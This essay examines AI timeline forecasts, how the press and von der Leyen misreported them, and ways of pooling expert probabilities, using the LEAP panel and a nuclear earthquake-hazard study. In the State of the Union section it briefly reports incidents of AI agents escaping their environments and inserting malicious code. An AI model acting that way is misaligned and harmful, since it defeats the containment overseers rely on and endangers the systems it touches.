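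The newspapers had less excuse for attributing Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, because the website named Lifland right next to the graphs. Still, visitors looking for the views of Kokotajlo, the famous lead author, could easily have missed this, and the team has since made his assumptions the default. When a reader of the correction asked whether the team had contacted the newspapers, the team said it had written to each publication's general address. One publication replied and denied that its article contained any error.

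### The forecasts move earlier again

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier. One milestone was the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, so more than half of Kokotajlo's real delay disappeared within ten weeks of the correction.

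The main reason was faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo now thought the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He also lowered his estimate of how long those tasks would need to be before AI could replace the engineers. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their dates only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

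The larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author.

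The forecasters had many reasons for the change, the biggest of which was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. When they kept only the runs of the model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

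METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that earlier dates were right but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

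The milestones had changed as well. A newspaper that set January's "superintelligence in 2034" beside November's "superhuman AI researcher in 2027" would again be comparing different events, this time exaggerating how much earlier the authors' forecasts had become. The full title of their November post didn't help journalists, because it continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" and leaves out the probability and the assumption that nobody slows down.

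### "As soon as next year"

Nine days later, the American military news site Defense One published Croxton (2026). The headline begins *'I was seriously wrong'* and continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year", and the line beneath it says that AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Neither gives a probability.

The phrase "may arrive as soon as next year" literally gives the early end of a range. It would be true even if the experts gave 2027 a 2% chance and expected superintelligence in 2045. But a reader who sees only one date will probably take it as the date the experts expect.

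A headline that attributes the 2027 date to "experts" doesn't tell readers which experts, and how misleading it is depends on whose forecast they compare it with. For Lifland and colleagues, 2027 was the centre of the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher and close to the centre for AGI. Readers who knew only that forecast would think the headline understated it. But 2027 was much earlier than the LEAP panel expected. In the spring of 2026, its median expert's answers implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

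The phrase also hides changes of opinion. In January 2026, when newspapers were announcing a delay, an editor could truthfully have written that AGI "may arrive as soon as next year", since Kokotajlo gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By November he and his colleagues put that chance between 35% and 65%, and the same words would still have been true. An editor could have shown the change by writing "AI 2027 authors now see roughly even odds of AGI by the end of next year", which is only a little longer and would have been false in January.

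Some people who followed the forecasts closely may also have mistaken a date at the edge of the range for the central forecast. Mowshowitz thought it was clearly wrong to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but worried that others were starting to treat it as the baseline "rather than a possibility". This was his impression, and he did not count how many people were doing so.

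## The European Commission president's forecast of human-like AI reasoning in 2026

Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and seven-year budgets. On 20 May 2025 she told a conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, in 2019 and 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the Commission now expected this "already next year". Her claim was similar to Defense One's report eighteen months later that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year", but she did not say "may".

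In this passage of her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen used AI only as an example of why the next EU budget should be easier to change. The EU had committed 90% of the current budget in advance, and its provisions for flexibility were worth less than 4% of the total. After the two sentences on AI, she said nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which would therefore "need to respond fast". She then made the same argument about storms, floods and heatwaves.

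She had been more careful three months earlier, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, when she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." Some people did expect this, but in May she said "we" instead of "some", which gave listeners good reason to take the date as the Commission's own forecast.

### Where the date came from

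The Commission disclosed the basis for the forecast only after what an open letter to von der Leyen calls a "lengthy process". According to the letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) quotes at length, she had relied on statements by the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the leading AI developers, and Nvidia sells them chips. All three companies gain if governments and investors believe that AI is about to become far more capable.

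Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Huang said in March 2024 that within about five years AI would do well on any test people take. "Next year" was therefore close to the early end of the company leaders' forecasts, but the Commission president presented it as the expected date.

The 2050 date is similar to those independent forecasters were giving when the EU negotiated its current budget. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, for instance, was around 2050 in early 2020. If the Commission took its old date from people like him and its new one from company leaders, some of the 24-year change came from switching forecasters, a mistake newspapers also made with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates in January 2026.

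### What a fair summary would have said

Von der Leyen could have chosen other forecasts in May 2025. The most useful question for her purpose was whether AI would match people before the next budget ends in 2034.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Compared with the 2028–2034 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen | AI "approaches" human reasoning | 2026, no probability given | Before it |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 (median) | During it |
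| Lifland | AGI | 2031 (median) | During it |
| AI Impacts survey of 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | 2047 (50% probability) | After it |
| AI Impacts survey of 2023 | Full automation of labour is feasible | 2116 (50% probability) | After it |

The forecasts are about different events, and approaching human reasoning is surely the easiest of them, so some of the spread does not reflect disagreement. But the table shows that well-informed people disagreed about whether human-level AI would arrive during the next budget or long after it. The survey's respondents, taken together, also gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027, so a very early date was a minority view but not absurd.

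She could have said, "In one year, AI researchers moved their even-odds date for human-level AI from 2060 to 2047, and some forecasters now expect it before our next budget ends." With only a few more words than she used, she would have reported how the views of one kind of forecaster changed, measured with the same question, and told the audience that others expect AI to move faster.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

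The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, published the open letter on 10 November 2025. It had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, two of its backers wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that it had more than 200 (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025).

According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the signatories demanded that von der Leyen retract the statement, evaluate companies' marketing claims diligently, and seek impartial scientific evidence. They called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They argued that by repeating such claims without checking them, she was damaging Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge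 and feeding a speculative bubble.

A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning had to stay flexible. The spokesperson described responsible planning as "preparing for different scenarios" rather than "guessing the future".

This was a better statement than the original, and the evidence supported it, since the researchers' own date had moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But it was only half right about the speech. Von der Leyen had said that AI would approach human reasoning, not reach it, but "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction by any ordinary reading. One reader of *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, a post about the speech on the forum LessWrong, had already suggested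 taking it as a general move towards earlier dates rather than as a forecast. Von der Leyen may well have meant that, but a listener would have had to ignore the date to hear it that way.

Some of her critics and some journalists overstated her claim. MLex summarised it as AI *reaching* human-level reasoning. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) described it as a statement about superintelligence. Shrishak and Birhane wrote that she had echoed speculation about "AGI" and "superintelligence", though she used neither word in the budget speech.

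The signatories were right about her sources. A government that wants to know what experts think should not ask three people who sell the product, and if it quotes them, it should name them so that listeners can allow for their interests. But the signatories did not represent the range of opinion much better. They objected to the idea that AI was "nearing human reasoning" at all, which placed them near the opposite end of that range. They also called a forecast about 2026 inaccurate before 2026 had begun. And they contrasted the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive, whether the predicted date is early or late.

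Early dates also came from people who weren't marketing AI. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before he published AI 2027, and he was warning that the technology might kill everyone. A reader who knew only the letter could easily have concluded that only people with a commercial interest expected human-level AI soon. The growing number of signatures doesn't help to establish how common either view was, because signatories choose themselves and nobody counts the scientists who read a letter and decide not to sign.

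### Whether 2026 proved her right

By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, work that requires reasoning few people are capable of. METR estimated that by November it was also speeding up Anthropic's research. But even the AI 2027 team did not think AGI had arrived.

So the forecast came true if "human reasoning" means solving some of the hardest problems people work on. If it means matching people at nearly all cognitive work, AI had not got there, but it had come closer, which is all that "approach" strictly requires. An enthusiast could have called the forecast correct on the day of the speech, and a sceptic could keep denying it for as long as AI fails at anything people find easy.

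To score the forecast, someone would need to know which people AI has to match, on which tasks, how reliably and at what cost, and how close counts as approaching. The LEAP panel's question about AGI specifies most of these details, and the panel judges the outcome. Von der Leyen also gave no probability, so even if people agreed on the outcome, they would learn little about how good her forecast was.

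The Commission's mistake was to use only company leaders' views and present the result as its own expectation. The same method will produce an early date next time, whether or not the evidence supports one. AI's results in 2026 can show how close the forecast was, but not whether the Commission chose it well. The signatories also confused these two questions when they treated the company leaders' financial interest as a reason to call the claim inaccurate. That interest is a reason to check the forecast against others, but it doesn't make the forecast false, and company leaders' near-term predictions have so far been only a little too optimistic.

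### A budget that needed no date

The date added nothing to von der Leyen's argument against a rigid budget and fitted it rather badly. If the Commission had known that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, before the next budget began, it could have planned for that. A rigid budget is dangerous because the future is uncertain. She made this point in her next sentence, when she said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead. Her example of natural disasters worked without a date. She said nobody can predict where the next flood will come, only that floods will be more frequent.

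She needed only the premise that expectations about AI can change a great deal within seven years. Both the disagreement among experts and the 13-year shift in the researchers' forecast support this premise. A listener who expected AGI in 2028 and one who expected it in 2060 could both have accepted the premise, provided neither was certain.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of €2 trillion, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Euronews (2025) reported that the number of programmes would fall from 52 to 16 and that part of the money would have no assigned purpose at the start. "Not everything should be decided once for seven years," she said. These changes make about as much sense whether AI matches people in 2026 or in 2046. But wide uncertainty is not enough to determine how much money to leave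 unassigned, which depends on how much flexibility would harm the regions and farmers who want to know their funding years ahead, and on how the budget would perform in different futures. Planners use robust plans to address this kind of question.

Other EU decisions depend more on the date. Shrishak and Birhane point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says that the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres are expensive and already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. If their builders expect a leap in AI that comes decades late, the EU could end up with capacity it doesn't need. The Commission published the plan a month before the budget speech, so the speech did not cause this, and there are reasons unrelated to AGI to want data centres.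 But a badly chosen forecast could do real damage here, which it could not do in the argument for a flexible budget.

### "Pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen relied on company leaders again in her State of the Union speech of 16 September 2026, this time to argue for caution. She called for Europe to help "pace the frontier" by slowing development of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring the main AI laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts to slow down. It also includes a commitment to work more with like-minded countries on evaluating models, verification and early warning. According to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026), she did not give a date for the meeting or name the companies she would invite.

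Soares and Jahangir (2026) report von der Leyen's reasons in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*. She warned that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that models which improve themselves were a growing danger. She pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their environments and inserted malicious code. She also said that the chief executives of AI companies "tell us that it is time to slow down on the self-recursive ...", and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

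Von der Leyen presented the opinion of some company leaders as if it were unanimous. Amodei had coined "pace the frontier" in an essay four days before the speech, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. But Stanciuc reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed the day before she spoke, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

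Her case was still stronger than in 2025, because part of it rested on past incidents that others could investigate. It was also less obviously in the companies' interest, although Amodei had asked for an exemption from American competition law so that rivals could coordinate, and the companies might want that for other reasons. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called her "unusually direct" about the risks. He also told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for any system that its developer cannot show to be under meaningful human control.

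## Pooling expert probabilities: the panel that was asked about Millennium Prize problems

On 10 November 2025, the day the open letter to von der Leyen appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute released the first results from its LEAP panel, which surveys expert opinion more systematically than quoting three chief executives. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, whom the institute chose because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute usually pools the experts' answers by taking the median, as it did later to arrive at 2050 for AGI.

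In August and September 2025 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for solving each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

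| By the end of | A quarter of experts said at most | Median | A quarter said at least | A tenth said at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

Less than a year after the survey closed, AI solved one of the problems. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the equations sometimes break down under extreme conditions. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they reached the result on 5 September 2026, 88 hours after the first agent started. OpenAI's models took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

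On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. The two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

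The experts who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. That period ended about two months before OpenAI's result. Experts who gave low probabilities tended to ignore or dismiss such statements from companies. They pointed out that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, and that AI's successes in school olympiads involved problems a gifted teenager can finish in an afternoon. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

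### What the panel was really forecasting

Whether the event to which the panel gave a 10% chance has already happened, more than a year before the deadline, depends on the question's detailed conditions. LEAP will count a problem as solved only after a credible report from the Clay Institute. If people did part of the work, most of a group of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and that nobody was likely to have produced it without AI.

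The requirement about AI's contribution should cause little trouble. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The words "substantially assist" were meant to cover such work. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) says a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, then wait at least two years and gain general acceptance before the institute will consider it. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of its challenges. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) explains that the institute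 is withholding the prize because it wants mathematicians to understand and accept Anthropic's proof, and a computer check alone does not meet its rules.

If LEAP waits for the prize, neither proof can count before late 2028, and the forecast for 2027 will resolve as "no" even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's report, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2% for 2027 mainly because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If LEAP does wait, his 2% will earn an almost perfect score, and the experts who gave 45% or more for 2027 will score badly, although they were the closest to right about AI.

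The median of 10% for 2027 therefore combines the views of experts who thought AI could not do the mathematics in time with those of experts who thought the Clay Institute could not confirm it in time. No pooling rule can separate the two views afterwards. Mayland warns that a poorly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions", and this question was poorly defined for an official who wanted to know what AI would be capable of.

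Other forecasters were given different versions of the question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, but did not require the prize to be awarded. At one point its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. In *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next of the problems to be solved, and the forecast in late 2025 was 38%. A journalist could have reported 20%, 26.5% or 38% as the forecast for AI and the Millennium problems.

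### Combining probabilities

The pooled probability also depends on the pooling rule. For example, three experts might give 10%, 20% and 50%, the panel's lower quartile, median and upper quartile for 2030.

The median is the middle answer, 20%. It would still be 20% if the third expert had said 99%. This protects the result from a few wild answers, but it also means the strength of a minority's conviction has no effect on it.

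The linear pool, the equally weighted average that AI Impacts used for its dates, gives 80% divided by 3, or about 27%. LEAP's published figures imply that its average for 2030 was higher than its median. The average would be between about 22%, if all the experts gave the lowest answers consistent with those figures, and about 40%, if they all gave the highest.

Murphy and colleagues do use the average when a question has several possible outcomes, because medians need not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their probability among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60. The medians are 30%, 30% and 10%, which leaves 30% unaccounted for. The averages are 33%, 40% and 27%, which add up to 100%.

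A third rule works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If o₁ is the first expert's odds, and so on, the geometric mean of the odds is

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the pooled probability is o / (1 + o). The three experts' odds are 1/9, 1/4 and 1. Multiplied together they make 1/36, the cube root of that is about 0.30, and 0.30 divided by 1.30 is 23%. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. The rule therefore takes very small and very large probabilities seriously. It can take them too seriously, because a single expert who says 0% pulls the whole pool down to 0%.

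All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be too cautious. If two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, citing a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated.

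Extremising is a correction for this. It pushes the pooled odds away from even by raising them to a power a, greater than 1:

o* = o^a

With a = 2, the two forecasters' odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. With a = 1.5, the three experts' pooled odds fall from 0.30 to 1/6, and the probability from 23% to 14%. The correction is right only if the forecasters have different evidence. If they have all read the same articles, each has already counted that evidence, and extremising counts it again.

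The value of a has to be estimated from many earlier questions with known answers, because it can't be worked out from the forecasts alone. Bots answer enough questions to make this possible. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on forecasting bots, finds that combining forecasts and recalibrating them afterwards both help. The review also reports that 86% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts, but this is weak evidence that combining helps without the figure for the losing bots.

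### Combining dates

Dates are also hard to pool, because there are two different things to average. Suppose one forecaster expects an event around 2030 and another around 2060.

| Year | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2032 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2058 | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2060 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
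| 2062 | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

The last column is the linear pool. It peaks at 2030 and again at 2060, so a reader can see that there are two camps.

Averaging the two best guesses gives 2045. Averaging quantiles extends this to the whole distribution. If Q₁(q) is the date by which the first forecaster thinks the event has probability q of having happened, the pooled date for each q is

Q(q) = [Q₁(q) + Q₂(q) + … + Qₙ(q)] / n

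The result is 25% for 2043, 50% for 2045 and 25% for 2047. It looks like the forecast of one fairly confident person, but both forecasters think all three dates are impossible. Quantile averaging makes more sense when forecasters differ by a year or two, because it gives a date between theirs without making the combined forecast look less certain than the individual ones.

The linear pool loses its advantage if someone reduces it to a single date. The running total in the last column reaches 50% in 2032 and stays there until 2058, so any date in between is a median. The usual convention is to take the midpoint, which again gives 2045. A government needs the full curve to see both camps.

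Murphy and colleagues publish such curves for questions about quantities. They ask each expert for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, then fit and pool distributions much as AI Impacts did. They then split the variance of the pool, a measure of its spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance between the forecasters' means

For the two forecasters above, the first part is 2 and the second is 225, so 99% of the spread is disagreement. Across LEAP's questions of this type, 51% was disagreement and 49% was the experts' own uncertainty. If most of the spread is disagreement, it may be worth an official asking why the experts differ, but if each expert is unsure, consulting more experts won't narrow the range much.

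A summary that leaves out either the disagreement between experts or each expert's own uncertainty makes them look more certain than they are. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and half of the experts gave a best guess between 9% and 30%. The middle half of the pooled distribution was wider, from about 7% to 35%, because it also included each expert's doubts about their own guess. The Millennium question doesn't require combining two parts in this way, because the single probability each expert gave already includes their doubt.

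### What one outcome can show

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. These are the scores for the three invented experts' pooled forecasts:

| Rule | Pooled probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
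| Linear pool | 27% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23% | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean, extremised | 14% | 0.73 | 0.02 |

After any single event, the pooling rule that scores best is the one that gave the highest probability if the event happened, or the lowest if it didn't. The proofs of 2026 are therefore no reason to prefer averages to medians. Choosing between them requires many scored forecasts, which the teams that combined Covid-19 models had and AI forecasters mostly lack.

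We can learn a little more about the experts from the outcome. Setting aside the question's exact terms, suppose one expert gave 80% for 2030 and another gave 20%. The first gave the event four times the probability, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the first by 4 to 1. This is useful but weak evidence, because events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five. The second proof adds less evidence than it seems to, because both proofs came from the same sudden improvement in AI.

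### Who has been right about AI so far

More evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose 169 participants also made short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Four concerned tests of AI, and these are the probabilities participants had given to what then happened:

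| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they too had thought each outcome less likely than not.

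Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The reason may be that superforecasters expect less change than experts do, which would explain why they did better on hydrogen but worse on AI. If so, their record in other fields is a poor guide to how accurate they will be about a technology that is changing unusually fast.

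Todd's comparison of October 2026 ranks the two groups in the same order. One of the clearest misses was on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, but AI had solved 94% by September 2026. Todd had joined the panel and expected faster progress than most members, but gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

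Todd's rule of thumb is that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will probably take six to 18. Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems fits this well, though a rival company delivered the result. Other statements do not, such as Elon Musk's in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to such statements, which makes them hard to score and easy to remember selectively. Todd's rule also covers predictions a few months ahead, so it gives little reason to trust the same people about AGI.

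People who follow AI, surveyed at the start of 2025 about that year's test results, forecast more accurately than a general panel looking to 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were less accurate on simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%) and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%). They also underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It is not surprising that they did better than the panel, because they were forecasting less than a year ahead and probably knew the tests well.

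Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked both groups to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and experts' by 0.20, so the gap between them more than halved. By then, superforecasters also expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than experts expected. Discounting superforecasters' current forecasts because their 2022 forecasts were too slow may therefore correct for an error that superforecasters have already begun to fix.

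### Why averaging leaves a shared error in place

Pooling usually improves forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' answers was more accurate than a typical participant's answer by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But the median did not clearly beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend.

The reason pooling helps is also the reason it has limits. Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, a shared error b that everyone makes, and a personal error that is independent of everyone else's and has a typical size of s. When n forecasters average their answers, the expected squared error is

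b² + s²/n

Adding people shrinks only the second term. If forecasters share an error that puts their predictions of a test score 20 points too low, and their personal errors are typically 15 points, one forecaster will typically be wrong by 25 points. The average of 25 forecasters will typically be wrong by 20.2, and that of 339 by 20.0. A larger panel makes the average more stable from one survey to the next, which may make it look more reliable even though the shared error remains.

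The Millennium forecasts look like a case of this. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.5% among superforecasters and 20.4% among experts, and different kinds of expert also gave similar answers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because many of the low forecasters used the same arguments about past rates of progress and the Clay Institute's rules. A much larger group did worse still. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind.

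Todd gives a plausible reason why so many people made the same mistake. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Forecasters who assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one all ended up too low. Extremising would have made the error worse, because with a = 1.5 the panel's 20% for 2030 becomes 11%.

Giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions can help, provided that some of them do not share the error. Here some did not, since a quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030, then about five years away. Murphy and colleagues reported this group's forecast for 2040 in their summary, but their abstract gave only the panel's median, 60% by 2040. An official who read only the abstract would not have learned of this minority's forecast for 2030.

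### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute also made a mistake with one of its most quoted figures. Its first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days, weeks or months. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way. The institute originally reported, in both the paper and the announcement, that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

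The experts were asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each description as the best match in December 2030, not for those probabilities. The institute had a good reason for asking it this way. No measurement can settle which description fits best, but the institute can count votes and score the forecasts against them. Still, forecasting that a party will get 23% of the vote is very different from giving it a 23% chance of winning.

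Three imaginary experts illustrate the problem. The first is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The second sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist calls it rapid, and otherwise expects no votes for "rapid" at all. Both could answer 23%, though the first sees almost no chance of rapid progress. The third gives a 60% chance that "rapid" gets 55% of the votes and a 40% chance that it gets 5%. The average vote share she expects is 35%, yet she thinks "rapid" will probably win. Some real respondents may also have misread the question and given a probability of rapid progress instead of a vote share, so nobody can infer from the 23% what the experts believed.

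Readers pointed this out in comments on the announcement, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected it. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The original wording had served as evidence that experts expect much slower progress than company leaders do. That conclusion has other support, such as the panel's forecast that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, but readers who quoted the 23% as a probability misreported the panel's forecast. The panel's 2026 question about AGI also concerned a vote, but it asked for a probability.

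## Earthquake risk at nuclear plants: expert panels that differ by orders of magnitude

The choice between a mean and a median matters much more when experts' probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred, as they often do for large earthquakes. In the 1980s two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Hazard here means the probability per year that shaking at a site exceeds a given strength. Large earthquakes are so rare in the region that scientists know little about what causes them. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to assess how likely large earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard, where one had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886.

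The Commission paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for a study, and the plants' owners paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for another. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes both methods. At Livermore, 11 experts mapped the zones where earthquakes start and estimated how often they happen, and five others supplied models of how shaking weakens with distance. Livermore paired each of the 11 with each of the five and used the 55 combinations for 69 sites. EPRI covered 56 of those sites, using six teams of earth scientists instead of individual experts.

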